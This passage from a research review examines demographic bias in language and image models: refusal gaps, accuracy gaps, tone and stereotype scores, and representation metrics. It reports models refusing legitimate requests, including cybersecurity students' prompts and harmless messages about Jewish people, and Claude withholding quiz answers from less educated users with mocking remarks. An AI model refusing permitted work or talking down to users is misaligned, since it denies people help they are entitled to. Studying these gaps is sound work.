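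The choice of detector can also change a conclusion about users. Li and colleagues used both a keyword search and a GPT-4o judge, which assessed whether the reply answered the question. Users aged 13 to 17 got the fewest stock refusals of the "I'm sorry" kind, because GPT-3.5 tended to steer them gently to another topic. The keyword search alone would have suggested that GPT-3.5 was most permissive with minors, but the judge's labels showed that the oldest users got restricted information most readily.

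Refusal rates can also vary with what users say about their role. Campbell and colleagues analysed 2,390 prompts from students who were defending computer networks in an American competition. All the requests were legitimate, so every refusal was a false refusal. Three 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. They refused 21.8% of the prompts in which students mentioned having permission, for instance by saying they were on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest.

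Students might have mentioned permission mostly when asking for something that sounded dangerous. To check, the team removed the statements of permission from refused prompts and tried again. The refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which suggests that the statements themselves caused some refusals. But models sometimes answer a request they previously refused, so part of the drop may have come from asking twice.

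Extra information about the user made a model less helpful here, as it did in the Gemma experiment, where a stated identity affected refusals far more than dialect did. An earlier study that Haq and Saldías cite also found that models withheld information more often from users who described themselves as less educated.

### When refusals depend on the subject

Khorramrouz and Levy tested whether models protect some groups from abuse better than others. They took 800 templates for harmful requests, such as asking for an article claiming that a group doesn't deserve education, and inserted each of 41 groups into every template. They sent the 32,800 prompts to three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Because a model should refuse all of these prompts, a lower refusal rate for a group means the group is less protected.

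All three models refused requests to attack Jews or Muslims most often, and requests to attack Taoists least often. Mexicans were always among the three nationalities with the highest refusal rates, while Americans, Canadians and the French had some of the lowest. Gemini and Llama refused more requests to attack transgender people than requests to attack men or women in general. For GPT-4o, gender made no statistically significant difference.

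A further 9,600 prompts targeted groups with combined identities, such as Mexican men. Adding a transgender identity to a nationality or religion with a low refusal rate often raised the rate considerably. Adding "men" or "women" to a group with a high rate usually produced a rate between those for the two identities alone. When a model refused a prompt for every group, its refusals were generally longest when the target was men.

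The findings on full refusals are reliable. A keyword search identified about 72% of all answers as refusals, and each model then classified its own remaining answers. For full refusals, this procedure had an F1 score of about 98% against human labels (F1 combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are correct). For partial refusals the score was only about 54%, and the two human raters agreed on just 49% of them. The results are therefore weak evidence on whether some groups attract more disclaimers than others.

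More refusals may be good for a group when the requests are abusive, but they are a burden when the requests are harmless. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jews and 11.5% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.6% of harmless prompts overall. Llama-3-8B refused even a message expressing the writer's pride in being Jewish, replying that it could not write something people might see as discriminatory.

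A single tendency could explain the results of both studies. If a model rates requests as riskier when they mention certain groups, it will block more abuse of those groups and also more ordinary conversation about them. Members of those groups would then be better protected from other people's abusive requests, but their own requests would be blocked more often. The evidence that ordinary conversation is blocked more is less certain, because the audit used different sentences for each group, and some of the difference may come from what the sentences said.

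The audit's figures don't show a general pattern of models protecting disabled people less well than racial and religious groups, which is its main claim about harmful compliance. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 9.0% of toxic prompts about mental disability and to between 2.6% and 5.7% of those about the other groups. No other model had its highest rate for a disability group alone. DeepSeek-R1-7B, for example, did worst on prompts about Jews (0.59%) and best on prompts about mental disability (0.05%). Most of the models had rates below 0.3% for every group, and differences that small mean little when two judges' rates for the same answers can differ tenfold.

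#### English and Swahili

Whether a model refuses a prompt about a group can also depend on the language the user writes in. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, combined sentence openings such as "A [group] is known for..." with descriptions of people by race, religion, age and six other characteristics. They translated the 4,900 English prompts into Swahili with Google Translate and had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash complete both versions. GPT-5.2 refused 169 prompts in English (3.4%) and none in Swahili. Gemini refused none in either language.

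Race and ethnicity accounted for 104 of the 169 refusals. Zhang and colleagues give refusal rates of 17.8% for "Black person", 11.8% for "Asian person" and 8.9% for "Jewish person". These figures are probably shares of all refusals, since they match 30, 20 and 15 out of 169. There were 50 sentence openings, so if each description appeared once with each opening, its refusal rate would be a multiple of 2%, and none of these figures is. The refusal rates would then be 60%, 40% and 30%, and the gap between subject groups in English would be much larger than the paper suggests.

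Zhang and colleagues conclude that particular English words trigger the refusals, regardless of what the sentence means. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't explain how they detected refusals. If they searched for English phrases, they would have missed any refusal written in Swahili. They also say that translation quality can't have affected the result, which is too strong. Native speakers found errors in the names of some groups, and a model can't react to a group it doesn't recognise. If the result holds, English speakers had more trouble getting an answer about Black people, while Swahili speakers got whatever GPT-5.2 produced without that check.

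#### Photographs

In *VISTA*, the signal of the subject's group was a picture. The researchers generated ten images for each of five groups and asked ten questions about every image, such as "Describe this person". They repeated each question ten times, so every model gave 1,000 answers per group. Four of the six models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. The other two refused often, and both refused most when the image showed an Asian person:

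| Model | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Middle Eastern | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 50.8% | 35.4% | 41.4% | 37.5% | 36.6% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 64.7% | 54.4% | 60.5% | 49.1% | 58.3% |

The range of refusal rates in the paper's summary, "varying from 0 to 65% across groups", includes differences between models as well as between groups. Within a single model, the largest gap was about 16 percentage points.

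With ten images per group, one image that a model always refused to discuss would add ten percentage points to that group's refusal rate, so a few unusual pictures could have caused the gaps. That explanation is less likely because the gaps persisted when the researchers repeated the test with ten real photographs per group. Some of the refusals were reasonable. Four of the ten questions invited guesses about character, such as what kind of personality the person might have, and a model has good grounds to decline those. But those grounds apply equally to every group, and *VISTA* reports that the gaps also appeared for questions about visible features.

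The two models refused in different ways. Averaged over the groups, Qwen2-VL declined explicitly in 10.4% of its answers, gave only a general disclaimer about judging by appearance in 21.6%, and returned nothing in 8.3%. Phi-3.5-Vision declined explicitly in 37.2%. A search for explicit refusals would have caught about two-thirds of Phi's refusals but only a quarter of Qwen's.

### Why bias scores miss refusals

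Bias audits usually score a model's answers, for instance by counting hostile words or asking an LLM judge whether an answer is prejudiced. Many discard refusals first, because a sentence such as "I can't assist with that request" has no content to score. Kashif and colleagues examined what this removes. Their prompts described Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. One set asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting a room to the person. The other asked what it would do in situations such as a request for housing help. Three small models, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, gave 360 answers to each set.

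Only Llama refused any prompts. On the questions about feelings, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans (72%) and 20 of 60 about Americans (33%). On the questions about actions, it refused 58 of 60 (97%) and 33 of 60 (55%), respectively. An audit that discarded refusals before scoring would have missed both gaps.

The team then added the refusals back and scored everything with seven instruments: two dictionaries of biased or hurtful words, a classifier for toxic comments, and four small LLM judges. The toxicity classifier flagged no refusals, and two of the judges flagged nearly every answer, regardless of content. The table gives the results from the other four instruments as ratios. A ratio above 1 means the instrument found more bias in answers about North Koreans.

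| Instrument | Feelings, refusals left out | Feelings, refusals included | Actions, refusals left out | Actions, refusals included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon (dictionary) | 2.16 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| HurtLex (dictionary) | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 judge | 2.38 | 2.03 | 6.19 | 4.88 |
| Mistral judge | 4.96 | 3.78 | undefined | undefined |

On Bias-Lexicon and the two judges, including refusals made Llama appear to treat its worse-served group better. Each refusal counted as an unbiased answer lowers the measured bias rate for the group refused. Suppose each group sends 100 requests, and the model refuses 60 from group A and 20 from group B. A judge flags as biased 20 of the 40 answers to group A and 20 of the 80 answers to group B, so the rates among completed answers are 50% and 25%. If the refusals count as unbiased answers, both rates become 20%.

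HurtLex is an apparent exception, but its ratios rose only because its dictionary includes the word "can". The software split "can't" into "can" and "t", so it counted every refusal as containing a hurtful word. Without that entry, the ratios with refusals included fell to 0.77 and 0.97.

No instrument that scores one answer at a time can detect a refusal gap, however accurate its scores, because the gap is a difference between two sets of answers. The Llama judge, which scored answers this way, flagged 17 of the 154 refusals, and in 10 of those cases its stated reason was that refusing service could itself be unfair. But it applied the same reasoning to refusals about Americans.

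The same arithmetic may have affected the Swahili study. GPT-5.2's rate of stereotyped completions about race and ethnicity was 39.2% in English and 51.2% in Swahili, which Zhang and colleagues present as a change in bias between the languages. Their statistics imply about 600 such prompts in each language, of which GPT-5.2 refused 104 in English. If the judge counted those refusals as free of stereotypes, the English rate among the prompts it completed was about 47%. Refusals would then explain roughly two-thirds of the 12-point difference.

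Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate and its bias score among completed answers. They also recommend counting answers that begin with a disclaimer separately. On the questions about feelings, 28 of 160 completed answers about Americans opened with a reminder that the model was an AI, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans. Counting these as refusals would have made the two groups look more alike.

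Even with both results, the bias score must be interpreted carefully, because a model may answer only the mildest requests about one group. After refusals were removed, the questions about feelings left Llama with 40 answers about Americans and 17 about North Koreans, and the two sets didn't come from matching prompts. An auditor can limit the comparison to prompts that the model answered for both groups, but here that would have left at most 17 pairs.

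The study can't show how common refusal gaps are. Only one of its three models refused anything, all three were small, and each set had just 60 prompts per nationality for each model. North Korea is also an unusual case, since Llama's refusals may have been a response to international sanctions rather than to the nationality itself. But an audit that discards refusals or scores them as harmless will miss a refusal gap whatever its cause, and whether or not it is fair.

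## Gaps in answer quality, tone and stereotype

An assistant that answers everyone can still give some groups worse answers. Auditors can establish this more firmly with exam questions, which have the same correct answer whoever asks, than with explanations or advice. People can reasonably disagree about whether an explanation is too simple or advice is too tentative.

### Accuracy on questions with known answers

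Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put multiple-choice questions to three models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B). Each question came after a short biography of the user, except in a control version with no biography. The biographies varied in the user's education, command of English and country of origin. The study used 1,000 questions from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions, and 817 from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

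On TruthfulQA, all three models gave fewer correct answers to less educated users and to non-native English speakers than to the control. On SciQ, which was easier, only Claude's accuracy clearly fell for less educated users, and GPT-4's small drops could have been chance. Accuracy fell most for less educated non-native speakers. Among highly educated users, country of origin made almost no difference to GPT-4's or Llama's accuracy, but Claude did worse for Iranians on both tests.

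The control is not ideal, because adding any profile can change how a model behaves, as it did with Gemma. But this effect can't fully explain Claude's results, since Claude scored higher than the control for three of the highly educated users. A bigger weakness is that language models wrote the biographies used to compare levels of education and English. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that such biographies tend towards caricature, which may have exaggerated the gaps.

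Results are mixed in tests with other signals or newer models, and a stated lack of education doesn't always lead to worse answers. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) cites later studies that found differences in accuracy and reasoning between users. In *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025), however, a small medical model, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, predicted harmful drug reactions more accurately for users with less education or unstable housing than for those with postgraduate degrees or private insurance.

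*KatotohananQA* (2025) tested newer models on TruthfulQA, but the signal was the language of the question. GPT-5 scored 97.7% in both English and Filipino. Every other model did better in English, including GPT-5 Mini (94.7% against 93.7%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (97.3% against 89.8%). GPT-5's result is encouraging, but it made so few mistakes that there was little room for a gap.

#### African American English

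In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models answer less accurately when the question is in African American English. A language model rewrote 2,850 exam questions and 1,333 logic puzzles from standard American English into African American English, following 11 grammar rules, such as leaving out "are" in "we are better". Seven models answered both versions. GPT-4 Turbo was the strongest, and five of the others were small downloadable models.

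| Type of question | GPT-4 Turbo, standard English | GPT-4 Turbo, African American English | Average drop across the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 82.1% | 74.5% | 7.3 points |
| Social science | 85.3% | 71.1% | 11.0 points |
| Humanities | 80.4% | 68.7% | 10.3 points |
| Logic puzzles | 63.8% | 62.0% | 3.8 points |

The paper's text gives average drops of 15.5% for social science and 18.2% for the humanities. The 15.5% is a relative drop, equal to about 11 percentage points, and the 18.2% doesn't follow from the paper's results. Even so, every model did worse in African American English on every type of question, and GPT-4's answers varied more when it received the same question ten times.

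Part of the gap may come from the rewriting. To check for lost meaning, Zhou and colleagues converted 100 questions back into standard English, and 93.7% kept their meaning. In one that didn't, "Which of the following statements about a remote procedure call is true?" had become "Which one 'bout remote procedure call hold weight?" If the rewriting left GPT-4 guessing among four options on the other 6.3%, its accuracy would fall by about 4 points, which is less than half of the overall 10.7-point drop on the exam questions.

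Native speakers rated the converter's realism 8 out of 10 on ordinary sentences, but exam questions are harder to rewrite naturally. In one answer option about procedures that "cannot call" others, the converter changed the phrase to "can't holler at". The experiment is good evidence that these models handled the rewritten questions worse, but weaker evidence of how much less accurate they would be for a real speaker of the dialect, who might phrase a technical question quite differently.

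### Answers withheld from some users

A model withholds an answer when it gives the correct answer to some users but declines to give it to others. This is almost as firm a measure as accuracy, because the model's correct answers to other users show that it could have answered. A single case could still be chance, so evidence of a disparity has to come from comparing how often the model withholds answers from each group.

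In experiments by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of questions from less educated, non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% for the control. These were false refusals, because the questions were ordinary quiz questions. With some less educated users from Iran or Russia, Claude declined questions on topics including nuclear power, anatomy, women's health, drugs, Judaism and the attacks of September 11, 2001. It told one user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

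Refusals also affect the accuracy figures, because accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by all questions, including refused ones. Suppose Claude is right on 90% of the questions it answers, whoever asks. Its accuracy is then 86.8% if it refuses 3.6% of questions and 80.1% if it refuses 11%. The drop of almost 7 points is due entirely to the additional refusals.

GPT-4 and Llama refused less educated, non-native speakers no more often than the control, so the models' lower TruthfulQA scores for these users must have come from wrong answers. This matters because users can see a refusal and look elsewhere, but may believe a wrong answer.

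Poole-Dayan and colleagues read Claude's refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of those to less educated users and under 1% of those to highly educated users. Some of the refusals imitated a supposed accent. If the 43.7% share held for less educated, non-native speakers, about 5% of all Claude's replies to them were condescending or mocking. The team suggests that human raters may have taught the model during post-training to avoid answering people it might mislead, but the experiments didn't test this.

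### Similarity between answers

For many questions there is no single correct answer to check, but a researcher may have a good answer in writing, such as the rest of an encyclopedia entry. A program can then score how closely each group's answers resemble it. It converts each text into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, and compares the lists *u* and *v* by the cosine of the angle between them:

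$$\text{similarity}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Texts with similar content have a similarity score close to 1. When there is no reference text, researchers can compare the answers with each other. *ConsistencyAI* (Banyas and Vispute, 2025) asked models the same factual questions under 100 personas sampled to match the US population. The models' average similarity across personas ranged from 0.67 to 0.91, with a mean of 0.86.

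These scores are hard to interpret as evidence of unfairness. A model's answers vary even when the persona stays the same, so 0.86 needs to be compared with the score for repeated answers to one persona. The score also doesn't show whose answers were worse, or whether any were, since two correct answers may emphasise different facts. Conversely, two answers can be nearly identical even though one gives the wrong dose of a medicine. Similarity scores are useful for finding pairs of answers that someone should read, but they can't replace checking the facts.

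### Judged quality

OpenAI's study of user names, by Eloundou and colleagues, measured quality on everyday requests. They took the opening messages of real chats by ChatGPT subscribers, mostly from late 2023, and had models answer each message again under different names. They left out later messages because those would have depended on the first reply. To protect privacy, the researchers had GPT-4o compare the answers and saw only totals and general descriptions.

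In the quality test, GPT-4o-mini answered 100,000 random requests under names typical of women and men, and of Asian, Black, Hispanic and white Americans. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and clarity. Average ratings differed by less than 0.1% between genders and by at most 0.15% between races, and neither difference was statistically significant.

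With so many requests, this is strong evidence that names made almost no difference to GPT-4o's average ratings. It is weaker evidence about factual accuracy, because GPT-4o was given only the request and the answer, with no answer key, and could have missed errors that GPT-4o-mini made. The average ratings were also above 4 out of 5, which suggests that many requests were too easy to reveal small differences in quality. *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI's public summary, goes further than the ratings support when it reports that "accuracy and hallucination rates were consistent across groups".

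### Tone and reading level

Tone is the least firm of these measures, because a difference can be real without being bad for anyone. Eloundou and colleagues looked for such differences without choosing them in advance. GPT-4o read seven pairs of answers at a time and proposed ways the paired answers differed, such as "uses simpler language". It then merged duplicates and labelled a large set of pairs for every proposed difference. The researchers kept only the differences that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of proposals.

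GPT-4o-mini was slightly more likely to use simple language when the user had a woman's name. When GPT-4o compared pairs of answers, it rated the one given to the woman's name as simpler about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Human raters often disagreed with GPT-4o. For a user who asked for help with the sentence "I are to finish this", GPT-4o rated one of two corrections as definitely simpler, while people leaned slightly toward the other. So the difference may be too small for readers to notice.

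Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, examined tone separately from access. They gave 30 requests for career advice to two older models, a January 2024 version of GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B. They repeated each request under eight stated identities that combined age, gender and whether the user was an immigrant. Neither model refused anyone, but GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps", with younger men than with older US-born women. Llama's answers were less positive in tone for older immigrant women than for younger immigrant men.

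The evidence for these gaps is thin. The paper defines hedging as a rate per 100 words, but every published average is a multiple of one-thirtieth, so the figures are probably counts per answer. If so, GPT-4 used 22 hedging words in its 30 answers to younger US-born men and 12 in its 30 answers to older US-born women. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues also made 224 comparisons between pairs of identities, across four measures and two models. Even if identity had no effect, about 11 would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. The researchers call the results exploratory and didn't correct for this.

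The study of posts about distress better supports the broader point that equal access doesn't guarantee equal treatment. In that study, models answered marginalised writers just as often as others but blamed the writers' identities more. A count of hedging words can't show that kind of harm, because tentative career advice may be less motivating or it may be more honest.

#### Reading level with and without safeguards

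Zhou and colleagues measured the reading level of the explanations that came with the exam answers. They used the Flesch score, which is based on sentence and word length and is higher for easier text. All seven models wrote simpler explanations when the question was in African American English. GPT-4's score rose from 40.5 to 48.5, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 46.9 to 58.0.

The models may have talked down to speakers of the dialect or matched the reading level of the question. Matching is plausible because Tonneau and colleagues found that their African American English prompts scored as easier to read than the standard versions. Simple explanations might suit many users, but they don't make up for wrong answers.

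Zhou and colleagues tested whether safeguards affect the bias by comparing how the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B and an "uncensored" version answered questions in African American English. Accuracy was almost the same (47.8% with safeguards, 47.3% without), but the reading score rose from 57.3 to 63.6 without them. They conclude that safeguards may limit the model's tendency to adapt its style to dialect.

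The comparison can't support that conclusion, because measuring a gap between dialects requires a score for each, and it left out questions in standard English. If the uncensored model also simplified its explanations for standard English by the same 6 points, the gap would be unchanged, and if it simplified them by more, the gap would have shrunk. The result is also weak evidence about output-side guardrails, since "uncensored" usually means that someone has altered the model itself to make it refuse less.

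### The harmful-stereotype score

Two answers can be equally good and still reflect a stereotype. If an assistant is asked the same question by Mary and John and suggests nursing to her and medicine to him, both may get sound advice, but the difference is a problem. Eloundou and colleagues therefore scored answers in pairs, one given to a user with a woman's name and one to a user with a man's.

The researchers showed GPT-4o the request and both answers but hid which answer went to which group, because it had otherwise labelled almost any difference as harmful, even after they swapped the groups. For the same reason, they replaced users' names in the answers with a placeholder. GPT-4o had to choose which would be a harmful stereotype: giving answer 1 to a woman and answer 2 to a man, the reverse, or neither. It judged every pair in both orders, because language models tend to favour an option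 for its position.

Because answers vary by chance, some pairs will fit a stereotype even if the name has no effect. The score removes these by subtracting the rate of reverse stereotypes. For a request *x*,

$$h(x)=P(\text{the pair fits a harmful stereotype})-P(\text{the pair fits its reverse}).$$

The overall score is the average of *h*(*x*) over all requests. A score of 0 means that stereotypes and their reverses are equally common, and 1 means that every pair fits a stereotype.

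For example, when users asked for 5 simple projects for "ECE", ChatGPT suggested early childhood education projects to Anthony 5% of the time and to Ashley 48% of the time. Otherwise it suggested projects in electrical and computer engineering. Suppose a judge counts education for the woman and engineering for the man as a harmful stereotype. If the two answers are independent, this pair occurs with probability 0.48 × 0.95 = 0.456. The reverse pair has probability 0.52 × 0.05 = 0.026. The score is the difference, 0.456 − 0.026 = 0.43.

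That is also the difference between 48% and 5%, and the match is no coincidence. If *p* is the share of women who get education projects and *q* the share of men, then

$$p(1-q)-(1-p)q=p-q.$$

With only two kinds of answer, the score is therefore an ordinary group gap. If both groups got education projects half the time, 25% of pairs would fit the stereotype and 25% its reverse, for a score of 0. The score also depends on how often the judge labels the difference harmful. If it labeled only half of the mismatched pairs harmful, in both directions, the score would be 0.215. A low score can mean that answers seldom differ between groups, or that the judge seldom labels the differences harmful.

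#### Results in OpenAI's models

Eloundou and colleagues tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, and all had gender scores below 0.1% on random English chats. Across tasks, the reverse rate was about a tenth of the forward rate, so chance can't explain most of the stereotyped differences that GPT-4o identified.

The average hides large differences between tasks. Requests to write a story had the highest scores, probably because the user leaves so many choices to the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored above 2% on stories, while the newer models scored below 1% on every task. Racial scores were mostly lower than gender scores, but slightly higher for travel, where the model might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian name.

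These scores exclude refusals. GPT-4o tended to rate it as harmful when a model refused one name and answered another, even if refusals were equally common for both groups. Refusals occurred at a rate of around 1% and stereotypes at around 0.1%, so those chance differences would have outweighed the stereotypes in the score. The researchers checked refusal rates separately and noted that a "chatbot which never responds has zero name bias".

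#### The effect of post-training

Eloundou and colleagues also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training that rewards preferred answers. On 19 tasks chosen partly because they showed bias, the final models' gender scores were on average about a fifth as high as before. Scores fell to 8% of their earlier level for GPT-4o-mini, 26% for GPT-4o, 31% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 37% for GPT-4 Turbo.

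One user asked, "What is 44:4". Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o-mini answered that this was a ratio of adults to infants when the user's name was Melissa, and that it concerned chromosomes and genetic algorithms when the name was Anthony. The final model answered that 44 divided by 4 is 11 for both names. The stereotype disappeared because the model became better at the task, and understanding requests better could also explain part of the improvement in other cases.

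This is good evidence that training can greatly reduce stereotyped differences in everyday answers. Training changes the model itself, so the result doesn't show that a filter or rewriter added afterwards would do the same. A lower score shows that the association between names and roles affects the model's answers less on these tasks, but it doesn't prove that the model has lost the association.

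#### Agreement with human raters

To check GPT-4o's judgments, the researchers had 40 people rate each of about 50 pairs of answers per comparison. They checked other judges the same way. The table gives each judge's correlation with the average human rating and how often the two agreed on the direction of the stereotype.

| Groups compared | GPT-4o: correlation | GPT-4o: same direction | Llama 3.1 405B: correlation | Llama 3.1 405B: same direction |
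|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% | 0.82 | 87% |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68% | 0.77 | 68% |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 74% | 0.66 | 46% |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 42% | 0.69 | 58% |

The gender scores are therefore much more dependable than the racial ones. GPT-4o may have found fewer harmful racial stereotypes because there were fewer, or because it missed some that people would have noticed. Eloundou and colleagues write that judge models from other companies didn't agree substantially better with people. That is true for gender, but for Hispanic and white users, Llama 3.1 405B's correlation with human ratings was twice as high as GPT-4o's.

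### Why the studies disagree

OpenAI found no significant gap in quality, while the tests with biographies and dialect found large ones. These results are compatible, mainly because the studies compared different groups. OpenAI compared names associated with gender and race. A model can infer little from a name such as Ashley about whether the user finished school or speaks English fluently, so it could treat all names alike and still give less educated users worse answers.

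The signals also differed in strength. Poole-Dayan and colleagues put a vivid biography directly before the question. When Eloundou and colleagues supplied a name through Custom Instructions, the model also received OpenAI's standard message that the profile was "not relevant to 99% of requests", with an instruction to acknowledge the profile only when the request related directly to it. This instruction alone could shrink a gap, which may be why stereotype scores were higher when the name came from ChatGPT's memory.

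However, a stronger signal doesn't necessarily reveal different problems. In a further experiment, Eloundou and colleagues replaced names with statements such as "I'm a woman. I live in Canada." Across 12 tasks, the resulting scores correlated at 0.98 with those from names. The paper's text and chart seem inconsistent about which signal produced the higher scores.

Finally, exams can reveal errors that may be hard to detect in everyday chats. Suppose a model's accuracy is 10 percentage points lower for one group, but only on difficult questions, which make up 2% of everyday requests. The group's overall accuracy would then fall by 0.2 points. The everyday figure is more representative for most users, but a student who relies on the assistant for hard questions would experience something closer to the exam result.

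### Tailoring and unfair difference

Some differences between answers are correct. US law requires men but not women to register for a possible military draft, so a man and a woman who ask whether they must register should get different answers. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that research on bias too often treats any difference between groups as unfair. They classify 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models as rewarding models that ignore group differences.

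Their own test has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. One question asks which headpiece a clothing store that bans headwear might refuse to let an interviewee wear: a baseball cap or a hijab. A third option treats the two alike. The baseball cap is correct, because US employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice. The main metric, difference awareness, is

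$$\text{DiffAware}=\frac{\text{questions on which the model picks the correct group}}{\text{all questions on which the groups should differ}}.$$

Random guessing scores one-third. A model that always answers that there is no difference between groups scores 0, although it would get a perfect score on many conventional bias tests. A second metric, contextual awareness, penalises models that distinguish between groups where they shouldn't.

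*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers an explanation for low scores. Models may recognise a relevant difference but fall back on equal treatment when they have to identify it and decide what follows from it in one step. Across four benchmarks and ten models, results improved when the model identified the difference before making the decision. This fits the explanation, but breaking a hard question into steps often helps models for other reasons too.

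These questions concern subject groups, but a distinction Wang and colleagues draw is also useful for users. Some differences rest on facts, like the draft rule, and an auditor can check them. Others rest on values, which the auditor has to state before calling a difference fair or unfair. A third kind is a bare association, such as women getting more stories with female heroes. Without further context, nobody can say whether the story should reflect the user, society or neither. OpenAI notes that some users might welcome that difference and others might not.

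By this standard, the accuracy gaps are unfair whatever causes them, because an exam question has the same correct answer for everyone. Withholding answers is almost as clearly unfair. Claude presented a refusal as consideration for the user, with its remark about life in a small village, but the user had asked the question and got no answer. Whether simpler language is unfair is a question of values. It is reasonable when the user asks for it or clearly struggles with the text, and much less reasonable when the model infers the need from a dialect or a woman's name.

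The arguments are most evenly matched on whether an assistant should draw inferences from a user's name. Eloundou and colleagues note that a name can't reliably reveal someone's group, but that adapting to what it suggests might satisfy more users on average. Suppose that 60% of the Ashleys who ask about "ECE" mean early childhood education, and only 10% of the Anthonys do. Guessing by name would then be right more often than giving everyone engineering projects, but it would guess wrong for the female engineers, whom the stereotype already disadvantages. Offering both kinds of project, or asking which one the user meant, avoids the guess but makes the exchange slightly longer.

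## Gaps in who appears in the output

A user who asks for a picture of "a doctor" leaves the doctor's gender, age and skin tone to the model. Any one picture is acceptable, but if nearly all the model's pictures show men, women are underrepresented. The representation rate measures this as the share of outputs in which people of a given group appear. It usually concerns subject groups, because the request gives the model no information about the user.

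### Calculating a representation rate

To measure gaps in who appears, a researcher sends a neutral request many times, labels the person in each output, calculates each group's share and compares the shares with a target. In the March 2026 benchmark *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues asked ten models for 160 pictures of each of 52 occupations. A program labelled each person's apparent gender, age band and skin tone. With 160 pictures, a measured share of 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

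How often a group appears in the output depends on the wording of the request. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, had people label about 2,000 pictures from the image model Stable Diffusion. Women appeared in 19% of the pictures when the request was for the face of "an individual" and in 55% when it was for the face of "a person".

Researchers also need to compare each group's share with the target within each occupation before averaging across occupations, because a model that drew only male engineers and only female nurses, in equal numbers, would show 50% women overall.

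### Measures of uneven shares

Suppose four groups make up 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the people in a model's pictures. Let *p*<sub>*i*</sub> be the share of group *i*, *q*<sub>*i*</sub> its target share (here 25%) and *k* the number of groups. Four common measures give:

$$\text{largest minus smallest}=0.7-0.1=0.6$$

$$\text{pairwise disparity}=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i<j}|p_i-p_j|=\frac{3\times0.6}{3}=0.6$$

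$$\text{total variation}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i|p_i-q_i|=\frac{0.45+3\times0.15}{2}=0.45$$

$$\text{Kullback–Leibler divergence}=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}=0.7\ln 2.8+0.3\ln 0.4\approx0.45\text{ nats}$$

The pairwise formula comes from Zhao and colleagues. It divides by *k* − 1 so that the result runs from 0 to 1. A plain average over the six pairs of groups would give 0.3, so a reader needs to know which version a paper uses.

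The table shows how the measures treat other sets of shares, with equal shares as the target.

| Measure | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 70, 15, 15, 0 | 40, 40, 10, 10 | 40, 25, 25, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest minus smallest | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Pairwise disparity | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Total variation | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

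The gap between the largest and smallest shares leaves out the groups in between, so it can't distinguish the last two cases. Pairwise disparity can, but it can only test against a target of equal shares.

Total variation is the easiest to interpret. It is the fraction of outputs that would have to show someone from a different group to meet the target. It is 45% in both cases, even though one group is missing in the second. Kullback–Leibler divergence separates the two cases because it depends on the ratio of each share to its target. However, its values have no everyday meaning, and swapping the observed and target shares changes the result, which becomes infinite if a group never appears.

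When the target is equal shares, none of the four measures shows which group has the 70%. They can also fail to detect that some combinations of attributes are absent. If half of the people a model depicts are women and half have dark skin, both attributes look balanced, even if every woman has light skin and every man has dark skin. Zhao and colleagues therefore also calculate disparity for combinations of gender, age and skin tone.

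### The choice of target

People disagree about what the target should be. One option is equal shares. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that people who don't see themselves in a profession are less likely to think they could join it. But what counts as equal depends on the list of groups. If Asian is one of four racial categories, Asian people get 25%. FairFace, a widely used collection of labelled face photographs, has seven categories, including East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian, which would together get 43%.

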